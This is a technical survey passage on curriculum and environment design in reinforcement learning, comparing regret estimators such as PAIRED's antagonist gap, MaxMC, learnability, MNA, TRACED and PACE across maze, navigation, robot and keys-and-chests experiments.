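The first task, Lava World, is a 5 by 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The teacher places a goal that the protagonist cannot see. The protagonist loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and stepping into lava ends it with a penalty of 15 points. The teacher can put the goal in the lava, but those levels are infeasible when λ is −10.

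The return-minimizing teacher always put the goal in the lava, and the protagonist learned to jump into it immediately rather than spend time searching. Domain randomization produced the same behavior because most random goals were in lava. The regret-maximizing teacher mostly chose goals on the platform but kept some in the lava. Its protagonist had a lower worst-case return on feasible levels than FARR's protagonist.

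Under the reward rule, a goal in the lava can produce positive regret. The best policy jumps into the lava at once and earns roughly −15, while a protagonist that searches the platform for all 20 steps earns −20. The protagonist's regret is therefore about 5, even though no policy can reach the threshold of −10.

In three further tasks, simulated robots had to keep moving while horizontal forces pushed on their bodies. The teacher controlled the distribution of the forces, and the researchers tried three values of the threshold λ for each robot. FARR produced robust agents in all nine cases, whereas the regret objective worked well in only two. However, the test favored FARR because it measured the worst return on levels above λ, a threshold that FARR's teacher used to choose levels and the regret-maximizing teacher did not.

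Lanier and colleagues also ran the original PAIRED algorithm in Lava World, with the teacher, protagonist and antagonist learning at the same time. They trained a version of FARR in the same way. Neither converged, and their worst-case return on feasible goals never rose above −9. The agents kept cycling through nearly fixed strategies, while the equilibrium requires the teacher to vary the hidden goal unpredictably. FARR's objective gave no visible advantage without PSRO. The PSRO runs also used fully trained evaluators, so this experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from a stronger comparison agent.

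### How many levels a budget can cover

FARR trains four agents in each round, three of them only to evaluate levels. On the simulated robots, each evaluator trained for 6 or 7 million steps. Lanier and colleagues also trained seven agents on each of 121 force settings, or 847 agents per robot, to check which levels were really feasible. At 7 million steps per level, evaluating the 225,000 levels that Rutherford and colleagues scored in one navigation run would take about 1.6 trillion steps.

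Shorter training lets the teacher judge more levels but makes each judgment less reliable. With a budget of 60 million steps, a teacher could train evaluators for 6 million steps on each of 10 levels or for 50,000 steps on each of 1,200. If 1% of levels contain an important challenge, the sample of 10 has about a 10% chance of including one. The sample of 1,200 would include about 12, but if 50,000 steps are too few to solve them, FARR would reject them all as infeasible.

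*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a direct trade-off between the accuracy of the regret estimate and the number of levels judged. It adds that even long training on one level may not find the best policy. An agent may need to practise on easier levels first, which an evaluator trained on a single hard level never does.

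PAIRED can judge many levels with little compute, but the same paper argues that an antagonist rewarded by the gap gets no learning signal on hard levels where both students fail.

### A comparison on safety tasks

The paper on Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE) compares its method, which does not train a comparison agent, with PAIRED and FARR on tasks in which an agent must avoid failure, such as crashing a car or letting a robot fall. The return is 0 if the agent stays safe and −1 if it fails.

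FGE relies on the tasks being deterministic. If any version of the agent stays safe on a level even once, the best return there must be 0, and FGE records the level as feasible permanently. It trains a classifier on these records to predict which other levels are feasible. A failure doesn't show that a level is infeasible, because a better agent might have succeeded, so FGE gives failures less weight when training the classifier. FGE draws 88% of its training levels from levels the classifier does not yet consider feasible. Another 10% come from a store of levels that an earlier version of the agent solved but the current one is likely to fail.

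FGE had the highest safety rate overall. On hard levels, the paper reports over 50% more coverage than the best existing method. In one task, a hopping robot starts above two platforms and needs a difficult recovery move if it starts over the gap between them. Partway through training, FGE was starting the robot over the gap in a third of its levels, and its agent eventually learned the move. Neither PAIRED nor FARR concentrated on the gap nearly as well.

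The paper attributes this mainly to errors in their regret estimates, but the experiment recorded which levels each method chose and did not measure the size of those errors. FGE also chose levels by a different rule, and it did much worse without its deliberate search for unsolved levels, so its advantage can't be attributed to better regret estimation alone.

FARR was not among the leading alternatives to FGE, despite its stronger comparison agent. The two best existing methods overall used no second agent. One, called VDS, chose levels on which three predictions of the agent's return disagreed, and the other replayed stored levels. In three of the five main tasks, a return-minimizing teacher came second to FGE on levels that domain randomization had never solved, but its performance also fell the most on easier levels.

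The FARR runs trained each evaluator for 50,000 steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and evaluated three new levels per round, while the PAIRED runs sampled 32. If the 50,000 are environment steps, each evaluator had less than 1% of the training that Lanier and colleagues used for their robots, so FARR might have done better with a larger budget.

### Keys, chests and an exact answer

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The agent has learned a proxy, a goal that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended one on most training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether regret-based training prevents this, using an environment where a mouse collects keys and opens chests.

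The mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, slightly discounted for delay, and nothing for collecting keys. Opening a chest uses up one key. Common levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is nearly the right strategy. Rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects them all wastes time on keys it doesn't need and may leave chests unopened when the episode ends after 128 steps.

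Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates of regret:

exact estimate = best possible return − protagonist's latest average return

sampled estimate = highest return so far on the level − protagonist's latest average return

The mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level, so there are few enough plans to search them all for the best possible return. On a rare level, it can pick up three of the ten keys in 720 orders and open the three chests in 6 orders. There are 5 ways to interleave the two sequences so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest, which gives 720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600 plans. A program finds the shortest path for every leg of every plan and keeps the plan with the highest return.

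The sampled estimate can reverse the ranking of the two kinds of level, as these invented figures show.

| Level | Best return | Highest so far | Latest average | Exact estimate | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Common: 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On the common level, chests are plentiful, so some attempt soon comes close to the best possible return. On the rare level, a hoarding mouse seldom opens all three chests by luck, so the sampled estimate comes out as if the level, rather than the mouse, limited the return. Mead and colleagues make the same general criticism of a similar score, MaxMC, which needs at least one attempt with a high return. Such an attempt is unlikely on the hardest levels.

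### What changed when only the estimate changed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried each estimate with Robust PLR and with ACCEL. Both methods store high-scoring levels, and ACCEL also edits them. They varied the share of rare levels among the randomly sampled levels from 0.001% to 10% and tested the trained mice on rare levels.

| Selection method | With the exact estimate | With the sampled estimate |
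|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | Offered rare levels more often than random sampling did | Did not raise the share of rare levels |
| ACCEL | Learned the intended goal at every nonzero share tested | Did worse than domain randomization |

With domain randomization, the mouse kept hoarding keys until about 10% of the levels were rare ones. With ACCEL and the exact regret estimate, it stopped when rare levels made up no more than 0.001%.

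The low returns on rare levels reflected the wrong goal, not a general lack of ability, because the mice still performed well on common levels. On rare levels, methods with lower returns also tended to produce mice that carried more keys.

ACCEL probably suffered more because it adds edited copies of the levels that score highly. Robust PLR can only keep or discard randomly generated levels, which limits how far a bad score can distort training. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so an edited copy of a rare level was also rare. If rare levels scored highly and doubled in each round of editing, they could grow from 1% of the store to all of it in seven rounds. When common levels score higher, the same process crowds out the rare ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it separately.

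A further experiment changed how ACCEL edits levels. In one version, the final edit chose between many keys and many chests by a coin flip, so about half of all edited levels were of the rare type. With either estimate, ACCEL could then fill its store with rare levels, even when the random supply contained none. A biased estimate does less damage if the teacher has a plentiful source of the levels that the estimate undervalues.

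The sampled estimate also worked much better in a simpler task, where the mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With either estimate, both selection methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese when 1% of levels had it elsewhere, while domain randomization again needed about 10% such levels. The sampled estimate may work better here because the discount is only 0.1% per step, so any attempt that reaches the cheese within 128 steps earns at least 88% of the best return. One lucky success is therefore almost enough to estimate the best return, whereas getting one chest by luck gives only about a third of it.

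The keys-and-chests experiment isolates the estimator better than the comparisons between PAIRED and its rivals. Within each selection method, the learning algorithm, the supply of levels and the second term of the regret formula stayed the same, and only the estimate of the best return changed. Changing that estimate changed which goal the mouse learned.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a learned antagonist could replace the exact calculation, but the experiment did not include one. An antagonist trained on the same levels might also learn to hoard keys, which would leave the gap close to 0 where true regret was high.

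### The limits of an exact best return

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, even in this small maze. With 10 keys and 10 chests, the same method would have to check about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ plans. A more efficient algorithm could skip many of them, but it would still need complete knowledge of the rules and predictable results for every action. Where these aren't available, as in car racing, a trained specialist is the closest substitute.

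Even an exact best return can be an unfair standard if the protagonist cannot see everything it needs to achieve that return. In Lava World, an evaluator that trains with the goal in one fixed place can learn to walk straight there, while the protagonist has to search. The same problem makes a regret-maximizing teacher keep choosing the paired T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues. Reaching the goal in these mazes earns 1 and failing earns −1, so a protagonist that has to guess averages 0 and its regret stays at 1. Regret in their ordinary mazes cannot exceed 0.9. A learned antagonist that also has to guess would average 0 too, and the gap of 0 between the two agents would correctly show that the protagonist has nothing left to learn in these mazes.

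## Estimating regret from one agent's own returns and value predictions

The protagonist's own play gives an estimate of its average return, so the antagonist is needed only to estimate the best possible return. That estimate can also come from the protagonist, using its return on the current attempt, its highest return so far on the level, or the highest value it predicted for any state it reached. Any of these removes the need to train a second agent, but the estimate can then reflect only what one agent has done or predicts it will do.

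### Value predictions and the two standard scores

The learning algorithms in these experiments usually train a value prediction alongside the policy. At step t of an episode, the prediction V(t) is the reward the agent expects to collect from there to the end if it keeps following its current policy. After each action the agent receives a reward r(t) and makes a new prediction. The temporal-difference error compares the two predictions:

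δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

Here γ is the discount, usually just below 1. A positive error means that the step went better than the agent expected. The advantage estimate adds up the errors from step t onwards, giving later ones less weight:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ × δ(t+1) + (γλ)² × δ(t+2) + …

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 and no discount, A(t) is the reward the agent went on to collect minus the reward it had predicted.

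*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* turned these quantities into two regret estimates for Robust PLR:

positive value loss = average over the episode of max(A(t), 0)

MaxMC = average over the episode of (R_max − V(t))

R_max is the highest return the agent has earned so far on the level. MC stands for Monte Carlo, because the score uses returns from completed episodes. In car racing, the agent earns points throughout the lap, so later predictions leave out points it has already earned. The score there is therefore R_max − V(0), which uses only the first prediction.

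An invented episode has three steps, with no discount and λ = 1. The agent's value predictions are 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.3. Its last action either reaches the goal, for a reward of 0.9, or fails and earns 0. On an earlier attempt, it earned 1.0, the best possible return.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Temporal-difference error, success | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | |
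| Advantage, success | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Positive value loss: 0.47 |
| Advantage, failure | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | Positive value loss: 0 |
| R_max minus prediction, either way | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | MaxMC: 0.57 |

If the first prediction is accurate, true regret is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. MaxMC is close to 0.6 whether the agent succeeds or fails, while positive value loss is 0 when the agent fails.

### How the two scores go wrong

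Positive value loss compares the agent's current returns with its current value predictions. If the agent always takes a slow route worth 0.6 and correctly predicts 0.6, the score is 0, even if a faster route would earn 0.9. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* describes the score as highly biased for this reason.

MaxMC reduces this bias because a single lucky run with a return of 0.9 raises R_max permanently, but until that run happens, MaxMC is also 0. The similar estimate in the keys-and-chests experiment failed in the same way because mice that hoarded keys seldom earned a high return on the rare levels.

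Wrong predictions also distort both scores. In levels that end after one decision and give a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that succeeds with probability p but predicts v has an expected positive value loss of p(1 − v). Its MaxMC score is 1 − v once it has succeeded. If its predictions are accurate, v equals p, so positive value loss becomes the learnability, p(1 − p), and MaxMC becomes the true regret, 1 − p. But an agent that sees only a small part of a level may be unable to tell easy levels from hard ones, and will then predict similar values for both. The table assumes that the agent predicts 0.7 on every level.

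| Success rate p | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |

Positive value loss now ranks the levels in exactly the reverse order of true regret, and MaxMC does not distinguish between them at all.

### Testing the scores against success rate

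Rutherford and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in their robot-navigation task, where the robot senses its surroundings only through distance readings. They took the best agent from a set of PLR runs that used MaxMC. (PLR is the original version of Robust PLR and also trains on the new random levels.) They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, ran the agent on them again and plotted each score against success rate.

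MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered scored as high as those it solved half the time. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, as in the example above.

They conclude that the scores track success rate instead of regret, although they never calculated true regret for these levels. The inference is reasonable for solvable levels, where a higher success rate generally means lower regret. The plots come from one trained agent in one environment, but the levels the methods stored during training, averaged over three runs, support the same conclusion.

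| Source of levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selection by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The stores held even more solved levels than random samples did. Part of that difference is harmless, because random samples include impossible levels, where both scores tend to be low. But the agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve.

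### Selecting levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimate with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. PAIRED's best-of-two estimate gives the same value for two equally good students. They interpret p as the chance of a success the agent can learn from, and 1 − p as its room for improvement. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), regularly runs the current agent on thousands of random levels, calculates p(1 − p) for each and trains on the highest-scoring ones. In single-robot navigation, it kept the top 100 levels from each batch of 5,000.

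The test focused on the levels where each agent did worst. Each agent ran ten times on each of 10,000 sampled solvable levels, then again on its worst levels, so that bad luck in the first ten attempts would not count against it. In single-robot navigation, all methods did about equally well on average, but SFL did better on the worst levels. Only the failure-rate score restricted to solvable levels matched it. SFL also did best with four robots, where the usual regret estimates did no better than domain randomization. In mazes, it was ahead on the worst levels but not on the standard hand-designed ones.

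Two further experiments link the gains to the score. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability in place of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used positive value loss. A simpler score, which gave the same value to every level the agent solved only some of the time, still beat the usual regret estimates in navigation and in a second task with varied goals, though by less than p(1 − p) did. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from excluding levels that the agent always or never solves.

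The extra attempts added little time here because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel. A navigation run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with Robust PLR. The attempts would take much longer in a slow simulator. SFL also needs tasks that end in clear success or failure, and it gives a score of 0 to a level that the agent always solves, even if slowly.

### An estimator built for trained teachers

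A teacher that selects among random levels is limited to the levels that were generated, whereas a trained teacher keeps adjusting its levels to raise their score. If the score favors easy levels, the trained teacher learns to build more of them. When Mead and colleagues trained teachers on positive value loss or MaxMC, the agents trained on those teachers' levels did no better than agents trained on random levels, and usually did worse.

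Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), starts from a lower bound on regret. Suppose the level is deterministic and the value predictions are exact. An agent that has reached step k can get there again by repeating the same actions. If it then follows its current policy, it will collect V(k) on average. Some policy therefore earns at least the rewards up to step k plus V(k), and the best possible return must be at least as high as the largest of these totals. Subtracting the agent's current value, V(0), gives (leaving out the discount)

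true regret ≥ highest over k of [rewards up to step k + V(k)] − V(0)

In the three-step episode, the totals are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0.9 or 0. The bound is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 after the success and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 after the failure, both below the true regret of 0.6. Unlike positive value loss, the bound stays above 0 after the failure, because the agent had reached a position worth 0.6.

The argument fails if the level involves chance. If a fair coin toss gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the value prediction before the toss is 0.5 and the return after heads is 1. The supposed lower bound on regret is then 0.5, although the true regret is 0.

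In practice the predictions are also inexact, and one overestimate is enough to push the highest total above the best possible return. Mead and colleagues therefore look only n steps ahead. They also subtract a later total, which contains more real reward and less prediction:

n-step estimate at step t = highest total from t to t+n − total at t+n

The score blends the estimates for all values of n, using λ to set their weights, and then averages the result over every step of the episode. The bound applies only to the first step, but averaging over all steps worked better in tests.

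With λ = 1, the estimate at each step is the highest total minus what the agent finally earned. For the three-step episode, this gives 0 after the success and an average of 0.5 after the failure. MNA is therefore high when an agent does worse than expected from its position, whereas positive value loss is high when it does better.

This difference matters most when the predictions are wrong. In the one-decision example, expected MNA is v(1 − p). An agent that predicts 0.7 everywhere gives the four levels in the table scores of 0.63, 0.35, 0.07 and 0, which rank them in the same order as true regret. An impossible level would score highest, at 0.7. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. This rule also removes the signal from solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

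### Results with trained teachers and with replay

A score averaged over time steps suits DEGen, the teacher that builds each maze while the agent moves through it, because DEGen can receive each step's part of the score soon after the choices that led to it. The gap between two students' returns can't be split by time step in this way because it is known only when both have finished.

Mead and colleagues tested MNA in ordinary mazes, in mazes where the agent may need a key to open a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. In the key mazes, the agent can solve most random levels without the key, but every test level requires it. The table gives the share of test levels solved, averaged over eight runs.

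| Source of levels | Score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR | Positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen | MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

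In the key mazes, changing only the score raised PLR from 3% to 84%. In Sokoban, however, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that most solvable Sokoban levels are already hard, so a score that favors difficulty helps less.

DEGen's advantage over replay was small in these mazes but grew with their size. When the training mazes with keys measured 21 by 21 tiles instead of 13 by 13, DEGen's agents solved 80% of the test levels, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL. All three methods used MNA. Useful levels are rare in a large space, so random sampling seldom finds them.

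The comparison with PAIRED is less favorable to MNA than these figures suggest. Mead and colleagues also used MNA to train a teacher with the same design as their PAIRED teacher, which builds the whole maze in advance. Agents trained by the MNA version solved only 34% of the ordinary test mazes, while PAIRED's agents did about as well as agents trained on random levels, which solved 76%. The antagonist gap was therefore the better training signal for this kind of teacher, and DEGen's success depends heavily on how it builds levels. Mead and colleagues did not try the gap with DEGen. Such a test would be awkward to set up because two students who move differently would cause the teacher to build different mazes.

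In the key mazes with a whole-maze teacher, the MNA version solved only 8% of the test levels, and PAIRED also did extremely poorly. Mead and colleagues say PAIRED failed because the antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so it doesn't learn to use the key either, and the teacher gets no reward for making levels that require one.

### Adding errors about what happens next

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep positive value loss and add a measure of how unfamiliar a level's behavior is. A separate network learns to predict what follows each action, and its average error over an episode becomes part of the score:

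estimated regret = positive value loss + α × average prediction error

The constant α weights the new term. TRACED also favors levels whose use in training coincides with falling scores on other levels, a property Cho and colleagues call co-learnability. It otherwise follows ACCEL.

Their theoretical argument splits regret at a single step into an error in the value prediction, the immediate reward lost through a poor action, and a difference in future value. They prove that a wrong prediction of the next state distorts the future-value part by at most a constant times the prediction error. The proof assumes that a small change in the state can change its value only by a limited amount. It also assumes that the distance between the predicted and actual states is at most a constant times the network's loss. Squared error, which the paper gives as an example of such a loss, breaks the second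 assumption when errors are small. A distance of 0.01 has a squared error of 0.0001, which is 100 times smaller, and the ratio of distance to squared error grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

Cho and colleagues also claim that adding the prediction error makes the worst-case regret estimate tighter. This does not follow, because the proof limits only the size of the distortion. Suppose the distortion is between −0.5 and 0.5. Ignoring it causes an error of at most 0.5, while adding 0.5 to the estimate could cause an error of 1. The new term may still be useful as a sign of unfamiliarity.

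The experiments are more encouraging. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents solved 66% of trials in 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL. After twice as many updates, ACCEL reached 60% and Robust PLR 65%. TRACED took only 6% longer than ACCEL for the same number of updates. It also did better on a two-legged walking robot, and it roughly matched SFL in navigation with several robots without needing the extra attempts that SFL uses. Cho and colleagues did not compare it with PAIRED.

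It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the prediction error. In two ablations on the mazes, agents trained with the full method solved 70%. In one ablation, agents solved 65% without co-learnability and 40% without the prediction error, which suggests that the prediction error produced most of the gain. In the other, where the researchers set the weight of one term or the other to 0, agents solved 50% without co-learnability and 60% without the prediction error. The two ablations appear to test the same settings, so the difference probably reflects noise between training runs.

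### Scoring a level by how much it changes the agent

PACE no longer estimates regret. Yuan and colleagues run the agent on a new level, calculate the policy update that the episode would cause, measure its size and then discard it. Writing θ for the policy's parameters and α for the step size of the update, the score is

PACE score = (squared length of the change in θ) / α

The formula comes from a first-order approximation, in which a small step improves the training objective by about the gradient times the change in the parameters. If the update follows the gradient exactly, the change is α times the gradient, and this improvement equals the score. For example, with a gradient of length 2 and a step size of 0.1, the parameters move by 0.2 and the score is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4.

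PACE's score does not estimate the best possible return. A level scores close to 0 if one update there would barely change the agent, even if the agent is far from optimal on it. In the simplest success-or-failure task, where a single parameter controls the success rate p through a logistic (S-shaped) curve, PACE ranks levels in the same order as learnability, because the gradient is p(1 − p) and the score is proportional to its square.

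But a large change is not always an improvement. The agent calculates each update from a limited number of episodes, and random variation in their returns adds to the update's size. The experiments also used PPO, which makes several passes over the same episodes, so the updates did not follow the gradient as simply as they do in the derivation. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation rather than an exact account.

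A more direct method, Marginal Benefit, has the agent play the level again after the update and measures the difference in return. Yuan and colleagues estimate that each evaluation typically takes 1,000 to 10,000 additional steps, which PACE avoids.

In mazes, PACE's agents solved 83% of trials on 12 test levels, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% each for Robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for random levels. Yuan and colleagues chose their settings on the same 12 levels, so PACE's figure may be somewhat too high. They also tested it in Craftax, a survival game with many floors and enemies, where PACE earned an average reward of 31.2. Random levels came second with 27.7, ahead of PLR, Robust PLR and ACCEL, so choosing levels by value-based scores worked worse there than choosing them at random. They left a comparison with PAIRED to future work because its extra agents require such a different amount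 of computation.

### How these scores compare with the antagonist gap

| Score | Extra cost | Signal before the first success | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist gap | Training and running a second agent | None if both students earn the same | Weaknesses that both students share |
| Positive value loss | Almost none | None once the agent expects to fail | Better play that the agent does not currently show |
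| MaxMC | One stored return per level | None once the agent expects to fail | Levels where a high return is rare |
| Learnability | Many attempts per level | None | Slow or inefficient successes |
| MNA | Almost none | None, by rule | Better positions that the agent never reaches |
| TRACED | A prediction network | Yes, from unfamiliar behavior | High scores for unfamiliar but impossible levels |
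| PACE | One discarded update per level | Little if every attempt earns 0 | Large updates that do not improve play |

The third column assumes that the agent gets a reward only for success. In tasks that also reward partial progress, such as car racing, most of these scores give a signal earlier.

Using an antagonist can add hours to training. In maze experiments by Mead and colleagues, training with a whole-maze teacher took about 14 hours with MNA and 24 hours with an antagonist. PLR took 7 hours. Methods without an antagonist are not always faster, though, since DEGen has none and took 26 hours.

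Estimating regret without an antagonist is still difficult early in training, because an agent that has never reached the goal has no record from which to tell a hard maze from an impossible one. TRACED's prediction error does give a signal at this stage, but an unfamiliar maze produces that signal whether or not it can be solved.

A second agent still has two advantages. It may find a strategy that the protagonist never tries, and the gap between their returns then shows that a higher return is possible. It also gives a fair comparison when rewards depend on luck. On a level that pays 1 or 0 on a coin toss, the gap between the two agents' average returns is 0, which is the true regret. For an agent that correctly predicts 0.5, however, positive value loss, learnability and MNA (with λ = 1) all average 0.25, and MaxMC gives 0.5. PAIRED loses the second advantage when it scores the antagonist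 by its best episode.
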